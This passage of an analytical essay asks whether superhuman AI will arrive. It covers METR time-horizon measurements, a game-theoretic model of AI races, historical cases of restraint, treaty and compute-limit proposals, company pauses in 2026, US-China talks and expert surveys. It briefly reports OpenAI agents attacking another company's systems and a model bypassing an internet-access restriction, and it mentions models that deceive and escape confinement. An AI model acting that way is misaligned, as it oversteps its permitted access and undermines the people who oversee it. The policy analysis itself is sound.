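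By then the measurement had become very rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. A strong model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, so its score depends on the few longest ones. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. For Claude Mythos Preview, it reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

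A system also fails half the time on tasks at its 50 per cent horizon. If a job has ten stages that must all succeed, a system with an even chance at each will finish it about once in a thousand attempts. With an 80 per cent chance at each, it will finish about once in nine. This is why METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which is always shorter. Failure matters less if somebody can easily tell good work from bad, since five independent attempts at an even chance give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. A 50 per cent horizon is therefore a better guide to performance on work that is easy to check.

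OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 gives these success rates:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we fit METR's kind of curve to each column, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths, the 50 per cent horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, but the 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve rests on two points and the 80 per cent figures are extrapolated far beyond them, so the exact minutes are unreliable. Still, the figures illustrate how an AI can become much more capable on long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.

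They also fit Naam's complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's trend and forecasts based on it greatly overestimate the real tasks AI can handle. He found that the 80 per cent horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. Epoch AI had noticed that METR's horizon roughly doubled with every five extra points on Epoch's own index. At that rate, the 17 points between GPT-5 and Astra would mean a horizon more than ten times as long, or about a day and a half of human work, which is far above OpenAI's figures.

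Naam seems right that the test tasks are tidier than real work, which often depends on things nobody wrote down. But OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months, so his evidence for a gap is stronger than his evidence that progress has stalled.

### Persuasion, research and judgement

The prediction that AI will stall at the human level is also false for at least one skill with no answer key, persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The study is a preprint, and part of the AI's advantage may come from producing relevant facts very quickly, which would reflect speed more than insight. The result is still hard to dismiss because people gave real money. It is also a problem for confinement, which may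 depend on people judging an AI's advice on its merits.

Results are much weaker in open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge other people's work on their question harshly. Still, the agents fell short for reasons other than programming, the skill that most tests of AI research measure.

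METR found a similar weakness when it extended its tests in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relayed a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

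An obvious explanation is that developers now improve models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A computer can score a program or a numerical answer in seconds, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was good. Persuasion would then be an intermediate case, because a computer can't score how persuasive an argument is, but thousands of people can report whether it changed their minds.

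If this is right, AI's weaknesses depend on where feedback is available, and they needn't last. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking on buttons and menus, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, but were growing about as fast. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra completed 72.6 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. Judgement may be harder to improve, since there is no obvious way to score it in bulk. Judgement is also much of what people still contribute to AI research, so a weakness there could slow an intelligence explosion even if AI were superhuman at everything a computer can check.

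### Beyond what people can mark

A test with an answer key can show that a machine has reached the level of the people who wrote the key, but a perfect score doesn't show how far the machine exceeds that level. Human judging has a similar limit, because experts might well mark down a research direction that a machine chose for reasons none of them could follow.

Contests avoid the problem because they produce a winner. Chess programs kept improving long after they could beat every person, and their makers could measure the improvement by playing them against each other. Mechanical checking also avoids the problem. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and it ran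 to 17.4 million lines before Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. People would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis. If it does, Claude helped to prove something that generations of mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, and the proof could be verified without an answer key.

Even such a proof would not establish what Vinge called strong superhumanity, a mind better in kind than ours. A mind like a mathematician's that worked a million times faster might also find it, and we couldn't tell from the proof which kind of mind had produced it. Looking for results that people can't understand however long they study them might not settle the question either, because people also fail to take in a proof that is merely very long, such as the computer's part of the proof of the four-colour theorem. If a proof can be shortened by more than 99 per cent,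 most of its original length was evidently not due to depth.

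## Attempts to hold back a technology, past and present

Superhuman intelligence could fail to arrive because people decide not to build it, even though neither physics nor the tests so far show a barrier at the human level. Vinge thought no such decision would hold. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military and "even artistic" advantage that a law or custom against it merely ensures that somebody else gets it first.

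### The race as a game

Suppose that two countries each choose whether to build superhuman AI. If only one builds it, that country gains an advantage worth *g* and the other loses *l*. Whoever builds it, both countries also expect damage *d* from the technology itself, for example because it might escape control. If both build it, their advantages cancel and only the damage remains. The results for either country are:

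| | The other refrains | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| It refrains | 0 | −*l* − *d* |
| It builds | *g* − *d* | −*d* |

If the other country builds, a country always does better by building too, because that avoids the loss *l*. If the other refrains, building is better only when *g* is greater than *d*. If *g* and *l* are both 10 and *d* is 4, building brings 6 instead of 0 when the other refrains, and −4 instead of −14 when the other builds, so both countries build. Each ends up with −4, although both would have preferred to refrain together and get 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it fits Vinge's description of the race.

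But Vinge's governments are in deadly fear, so *d* should be large. If *d* is 30, a country that builds alone gets −20, and it has no reason to break an agreement that the other is keeping. It will still build if it expects the other to, since −30 is better than −40. Mutual restraint and a race are now both stable, and trust decides between them. If a country thinks the other will refrain with probability *q*, refraining is the better choice when:

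*q* > *l* / (*l* + *d* − *g*)

With these numbers, *q* has to be above one third. If *d* is only 12, it has to be above five sixths.

Inspections can supply some of that trust, and they help even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose *d* is 4 again, but each country has a chance *v* of discovering a secret project early enough to catch up and cancel the cheat's advantage. Cheating then brings (1 − *v*)*g* − *d* on average, which is less than 0 when *v* is above 1 − *d*/*g*, or 60 per cent. Vinge's conclusion therefore doesn't follow if each side expects to lose from the technology itself and can check what the other is doing. But a government that expects no damage from the technology has nothing to lose by cheating, however good the inspections, unless other countries can also punish it.

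Extreme pessimism about superhuman AI makes restraint easier. If the technology would kill everybody no matter who built it, a country that stayed out of the race would be no worse off than one that joined. In that case *l* is 0, and the country should refrain even if it trusts nobody. Much of the disagreement about whether restraint is possible is therefore about how dangerous the technology is.

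Real races are harder to stop than this one because they have more than two competitors. A country that is 90 per cent sure that each rival will hold back, independently of the others, is only 35 per cent sure that all ten will. Companies also bear only a small part of any damage they cause, so a race that matches the second case for the public, with *d* at 30, may be a prisoner's dilemma for their shareholders.

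### Four earlier cases

| Technology | Expected benefit | Visibility of violations | Capable actors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Small for nuclear powers | Very low | Dozens of states | A treaty, and a vast secret Soviet programme |
| Nuclear weapons | Large for states with strong enemies | Fairly high | Dozens of states | Nine nuclear powers |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Large for science | Moderate, since scientists publish | A small number of laboratories | A pause of about seven months, then safety rules |
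| Heritable genome editing | Small for most couples | Low until a child is born | Many fertility clinics | Widespread bans and three known births |
| Advanced AI in 2026 | Enormous | High for the largest training runs, low for research | A few companies, mainly in two countries | Undecided |

President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and feared that poorer countries would copy the programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme under a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet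 authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

Germ weapons research resembles AI research because permitted and forbidden work look alike. A fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax, and a researcher at a computer may be improving a translation program or the next frontier model. The expected benefits differ, however. The United States could give up germ weapons without much caring whether other countries did, but hardly any government feels that way about AI.

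Nuclear weapons are a closer match to superhuman AI in the benefit they offer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, yet only nine have them now, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Security guarantees from the superpowers helped limit their spread. So did the need for plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are produced in plants large enough for inspectors to monitor. Advanced chips might be a similar bottleneck for AI. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly stopped countries that didn't yet have the bomb, and let the five that had tested one keep theirs. An agreement to stop superhuman AI would have to restrain those in the lead. Its makers also expect to sell it, while hydrogen bombs had no commercial market.

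The pause on recombinant DNA was much more informal. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists to put off certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with containment rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Regulators later relaxed those rules as the feared accidents did not happen. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the conference with keeping research from getting ahead of the understanding of its risks, but adds that scientific rivals may restrain themselves where commercial rivals rarely do. It gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Asilomar is a good precedent for a short pause to work out safety rules, but not for giving up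 a technology, which nobody there proposed.

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison, and a third child was also born. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited the practice, five of them with exceptions, and none that expressly permitted it. Most couples lose little from the bans, because those at risk of passing on a disease can usually have doctors select an unaffected embryo. This may not last, since at least two American start-ups said in 2025 that they would research embryo editing, and parents who hoped for cleverer children would have more to gain from it than those who want to avoid a disease.

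In these four cases, restraint held best when people gave up little or when the dangerous technology needed a scarce material. The cases can't give us a success rate, because people who think restraint is possible tend to choose cases like these. A skeptic might choose encryption, which the same article mentions. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit strong encryption and largely gave up, since software is so easy to copy. The list may also leave out successes, because a technology abandoned early leaves little history. And we can judge each case only by the violations we know of, so in 1985 somebody could have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, despite American suspicions about Sverdlovsk.

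### Proposals for prevention

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign. The statement does not specify who would judge the consensus or enforce the ban.

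The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, had been more specific in *Keep the Future Human*, published earlier that year. He wanted to stop systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, while allowing tools that have only one or two of these. He proposed legal limits of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one. At full speed, 100,000 H100 chips would reach the running limit. At 40 per cent of that speed, they would take about 290 days to reach the training limit. The largest models of early 2025 had used perhaps half that many operations in training. Under his proposals, chips could carry hardware that stops them working unless permission is regularly renewed, and the makers of the most dangerous systems would be liable for any harm, even if they had not been careless.

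A technical team at MIRI went much further the same year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main provisions are:

- **Training.** Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ are legal but monitored.
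- **Chips.** Owners must declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors can check what it does. Inspectors also follow new chips from the factory.
- **Research.** The parties ban work that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify.
- **Enforcement.** If a country persists with a dangerous project, the others can apply measures such as sanctions, and in the last resort disable its facilities.

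An undeclared cluster just under the treaty's limit of 16 H100s, running at 40 per cent of full speed, would need about five years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. The training limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's and well below the estimated computation used to train GPT-4. People could go on using existing models, but developers could not train another of the same size by current methods. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

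*Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by a group of researchers and published in Mint, proposes that factories stop producing chips that can train large models and instead produce chips that can only run approved models, some with the model built permanently into the circuits. Governments would gradually retire the older chips. The plan is more plausible because the supply chain depends on so few companies. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to deliver. ASML buys its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss.

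### Would inspectors notice a violation?

The estimate of *v* in the game depends on what the violator is doing. Anthropic thought that AI training would be far easier to hide than a missile silo, according to Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026), an AFP report. The researchers in Mint agree that nobody may ever detect a small model trained on a single computer, but they say that going significantly beyond a model like GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A cheat would have to persuade the world all that time that the chips were doing something else. Both claims can be true, in which case the treaty is effective only to the extent that a model's danger depends on its size.

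That link weakens as training takes less computation. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that the software efficiency of AI has roughly tripled each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in about two years, and one that takes 10²⁷ would fall below the MIRI limit in a little over six. A pause based on chips alone would eventually stop working, so the group in Mint says its own pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient.

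But efficiency might improve much more slowly during a ban. If Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate is right and new ideas are nearly useless without large experiments, then limits on chips also limit the discovery of better methods. If ideas can largely replace experiments, the ban has to cover research as well. Inspectors would then have to look for work that may need only a few skilled people and a whiteboard. Such work would be hard to detect, which makes the comparison with biological weapons worrying.

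### Costs and other routes

Even a ban that inspectors could enforce might be a mistake, because it could delay medical advances. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Deaths from delayed cures are real losses, but there would have to be very many of them to outweigh even a modest reduction in the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If superhuman AI would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths. Counting only people now alive, that is the same on average as an extra 0.37 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion. A year's delay would therefore save lives overall if it reduced the risk by more than 0.37 percentage points. A person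 who thinks the risk is one in a million should reject the delay, and so should a person who thinks the risk is high but that nobody would use the time well.

Prevention also gives a great deal of power to whoever enforces it. Inspectors would need access to every large data centre, and the group in Mint suggests that some chips capable of training could remain in scientific preserves under international control. Whoever ran the preserves could be tempted to build what everyone else had given up. Proposals to slow development raise similar suspicions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that no AI future is inevitable and that regulation shapes what companies build. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Amodei proposed slowing a race that his own company was winning.

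A ban on AI would also not cover Vinge's other routes to superhuman intelligence, through biology, networks and closer links between people and computers, and no treaty could sensibly ban everything that helps people think. Vinge wrote that work on networks and interfaces proceeds naturally, often without its developers recognising it as a step towards superhuman intelligence. His examples included teams of people and computers at chess tournaments and better software for group work.

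These routes are probably slower. Children selected or edited as embryos for intelligence would take about twenty years to grow up, and a person with a brain implant still thinks with neurons. In Vinge's argument, most of the speed comes from computers, which a ban would restrict. The more serious loophole is a person who directs thousands of AI agents. Vinge would call this intelligence amplification, even though the machines would do nearly all the work.

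### The companies in 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In terms of the game, it would not refrain while *q* was low. By June, Channels TV reports, it wanted the world to have the option of a pause in which companies in several countries stopped together under rules that everyone could verify. Its co-founder Jack Clark said the industry had a gas pedal but no brake.

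OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August after its agents attacked another company's systems, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. After one of its models bypassed a restriction on internet access in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions are evidence against the strongest version of Vinge's claim, since a company near the front of the race delayed its work without any promise from its rivals. However, OpenAI paused in order to fix its security and continue.

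Amodei's essay of 12 September, which links to an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, argued for slowing down before an accident forced anybody to. He saw little point in the pause that others had proposed in 2023. Studying the dangers of AI on the models of that time would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria, he wrote, whereas current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

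1. Companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check whether the company keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

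Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted any slowdown to happen without letting China overtake the United States, and supported restrictions on the chips China can buy. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to accept embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the plan, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he doubted research would slow and suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse but would not stop an intelligence explosion, which requires only that the company use the model itself.

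On 30 November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and promised not to use any new frontier model for research on more capable ones until 14 days after training it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to working on security and safety, that more than a hundred other employees were following, and that smaller experiments continued.

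No outsider could check the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knew the original schedule and that Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough. In October the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market flotation documents, and in November it released two new models. The post still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Whatever it does for safety, a delay that rivals cannot see does little to persuade them to delay as well. The embedded evaluators were supposed to solve this problem, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

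### Speed limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for legislation because he thought voluntary measures were not enough. He wanted risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators, a general slowing of frontier development, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under an OpenAI proposal described in Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, regulators or licensed testers could block a model's training or release, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

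A compulsory wait can rule out the most extreme kind of explosion. In the earlier example, generations of machines took 24, 12, 6 months and so on to design their successors, so any number of generations would fit into 48 months. If the law adds a three-month wait to each generation, the waits alone add up to 25 years over a hundred generations, and the total time has no upper limit. But each generation could still be far better than the last, and the company could continue its research with the older model while it waited. The wait also has to apply to everyone, because a rival without it would gain more from each cycle as the cycles got shorter.

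OpenAI proposed limiting ability as well as speed. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They wanted limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and said these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

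To measure capability, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that typically gives the correct word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that typically gives it one fifth has a perplexity of 5, so a cap on ability would set a minimum perplexity. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. The essay also doesn't name a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. OpenAI does address Vinge's objection directly by asking for shared standards, so that cautious companies don't fall behind. It says that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it could not tell whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards.

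### Washington and Beijing

In November, Amodei called a halt "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI has benefits, and because he thinks people can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks which of these reasons matters. If Amodei is worried only about rivals, he should support a pause that binds all of them. If he would refuse even that, he is motivated by a preference that somebody build the technology rather than by Vinge's race.

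President Trump seems to prefer that too. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, he rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He also said he would not "stifle" the technology and called claims about its risks a hoax. If he meant this, his *d* was close to zero, and verification alone would not persuade him to refrain.

He nevertheless hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia accepted four voluntary commitments, none of which limits what a company may build. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists them as internal controls, a team to oversee the controls, an outside assessment, and a board committee to receive the reports.

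The accord may matter more for another clause, in which the companies agree to meet regularly about safety standards. American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on the pace of development. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google already faced a lawsuit alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption, and the accord might serve as one. A few days later, more than 60 popular video makers and other creators launched Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

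Beijing did not like Amodei's plan either. Alberto quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which called it an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. That reaction is unsurprising, since the plan included limits on China's chips. Export controls can slow a rival, which makes it safer for a country to go slowly itself. But the rival also learns from them that the other side intends to stay ahead, which makes it harder to reach an agreement in which both hold back.

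In September the United States and China announced talks that Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also planned a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested that a country might send a warning if an agent broke into foreign computers or an accidental attack shut down a hospital. Each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US official, thought these modest results might be close to the most that relations allow, because China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up.

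In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on the 19th. Bessent said they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI and not to let it act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. Bessent said the United States would keep restricting advanced chips, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported new American curbs only days before the summit.

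None of this commits either country to build less capable AI. Still, the incident channel and the exchange of test methods would give each government some practice checking the other's claims. They might also change a government's estimate of *d*, because officials who receive regular reports of AI escaping its limits may come to fear the technology more.

### Delay and permanent prevention

Everything the companies did in 2026 was a delay, mostly of a few weeks. A delay doesn't contradict Vinge, who claimed only that the singularity will happen if it can. To prove him wrong, restraint would have to last as long as anyone could build the machines, a far harder standard than the historical cases have had to meet. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is more than fifty years old, but any party may leave with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

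A worldwide ban with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have an even chance of lasting 34 years and about a one in eight chance of lasting a century. An even chance of lasting a thousand years would require an annual risk of about one in 1,400. Political institutions are rarely that reliable, which is why some writers have imagined handing permanent enforcement to an AI.

The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* and the MIRI draft treaty would both lift their bans once people could go ahead safely. By their standard, a thirty-year ban would succeed if researchers used it to learn how to confine or align a superhuman machine, but fail if they made no such progress or if the ban made the eventual transition more abrupt. If companies kept buying chips and finding better methods while a ban stopped only the largest training runs, the first model trained after it ended might be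 far more capable than any before it, and people would have had no experience with the models in between. The MIRI treaty and the plan to stop producing training chips would reduce this danger because they also restrict chips or research.

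## What experts expect

Surveys are the quickest way to find out whether people who study AI expect superhuman intelligence, but most of them could doubt an intelligence explosion and still be wrong. Survey organisers tend to ask when machines will match people. They ask much less often whether machines will far surpass people, and hardly ever whether people could confine such a machine or whether nobody will ever build one.

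### When machines will match people

The research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected answers for the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

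The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined answers give a 50% chance of this by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

AI Impacts also asks about "full automation of labour", when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the latest survey, respondents gave this an even chance of happening by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. It is 56 years later, and AI Impacts doesn't know why. Perhaps people think of a surgeon when asked about occupations and of something short when asked about tasks.

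AI Impacts calculates these dates with a method that assigns no probability to "never". In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half the respondents named the years by which the probability of an advance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and the other half gave the probability after 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The 1,714 answers about high-level machine intelligence produced an average curve that passes 10 per cent in 2027 and 50 per cent in 2047.

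The curves are gamma distributions, which always climb to 100 per cent eventually. A respondent might think the probability of high-level machine intelligence will never exceed 40 per cent, and so give probabilities of 10, 20 and 30 per cent after 10, 20 and 40 years. Her curve would still show the technology as certain to arrive. Respondents must also assume that science continues without major disruption, and consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt, so the resulting date does not indicate whether governments will ban the technology.

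Many invited researchers didn't answer, which creates the kind of problem Dominitz and Manski described. With a 10 per cent response rate, a view held by 60 per cent of respondents could be held by anywhere from 6 to 96 per cent of everyone invited. The true uncertainty is probably much smaller. In 2023, AI Impacts found that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were less likely than others to reply, but those who did had similar opinions about the chance of an extremely bad outcome. The latest survey may have a more important gap. According to its paper, it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts looks for names.

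### Whether an explosion would follow

In October 2023, AI Impacts presented some of its respondents with a version of Good's argument. If AI systems do nearly all research and development, the argument goes, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. Over less than five years, this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that the argument was "broadly correct", and 299 people answered. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers from the 2016 survey:

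| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents, 2016 | Share of respondents, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 17% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 21% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% | 23% |

Researchers apparently hardly changed their minds between 2016 and 2023 about whether an intelligence explosion would follow once machines matched people. If we count each answer as the middle of its band, the average probability they gave was about 43 per cent in 2016 and 44 per cent in 2023. Over the same seven years, their expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved 14 years earlier.

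The 44 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because somebody might find the argument broadly correct and still expect no explosion. The argument is only that progress "could" speed up tenfold if AI does nearly all the research.

Two other groups answered questions that assumed high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. In one, 298 people estimated the chance that global technological improvement would then speed up dramatically, for example by a factor of ten. The median answers were 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. In the other, 282 people estimated the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", with medians of 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty.

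The typical respondent in that last group therefore saw a 40 per cent chance that machines would match people and then go at least thirty years without vastly surpassing them. This is probably the best survey evidence that researchers take a long plateau near the human level seriously. If anything, it understates their doubts about superhuman ability, because AI Impacts counted machines as vastly better than people even if they did everything only as well but vastly more cheaply.

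People closer to the work seem more concerned about an intelligence explosion. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI agents would progress from assistants to autonomous developers of AI, but not about what would happen after that. Researchers who call a risk severe may still think it unlikely, and 25 interviews can't show how common these views are.

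Some forecasters are much more definite. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes detailed predictions, released an update listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) as *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and "superforecasters", people whose past forecasts have been unusually accurate. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It doesn't give how many people answered each question, but 264 experts and superforecasters completed both this survey and the panel's first, in 2025.

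The institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert answered 80 per cent.

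Panellists also predicted when this would happen, if it happened before 2100. The median expert gave 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80 per cent and a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that most panellists will eventually agree. The median answers give an 80 per cent chance of that and, if it happens, an even chance that it happens by 2050, so the overall chance of agreement by 2050 is only 40 per cent. The overall chance reaches one half in about 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts.

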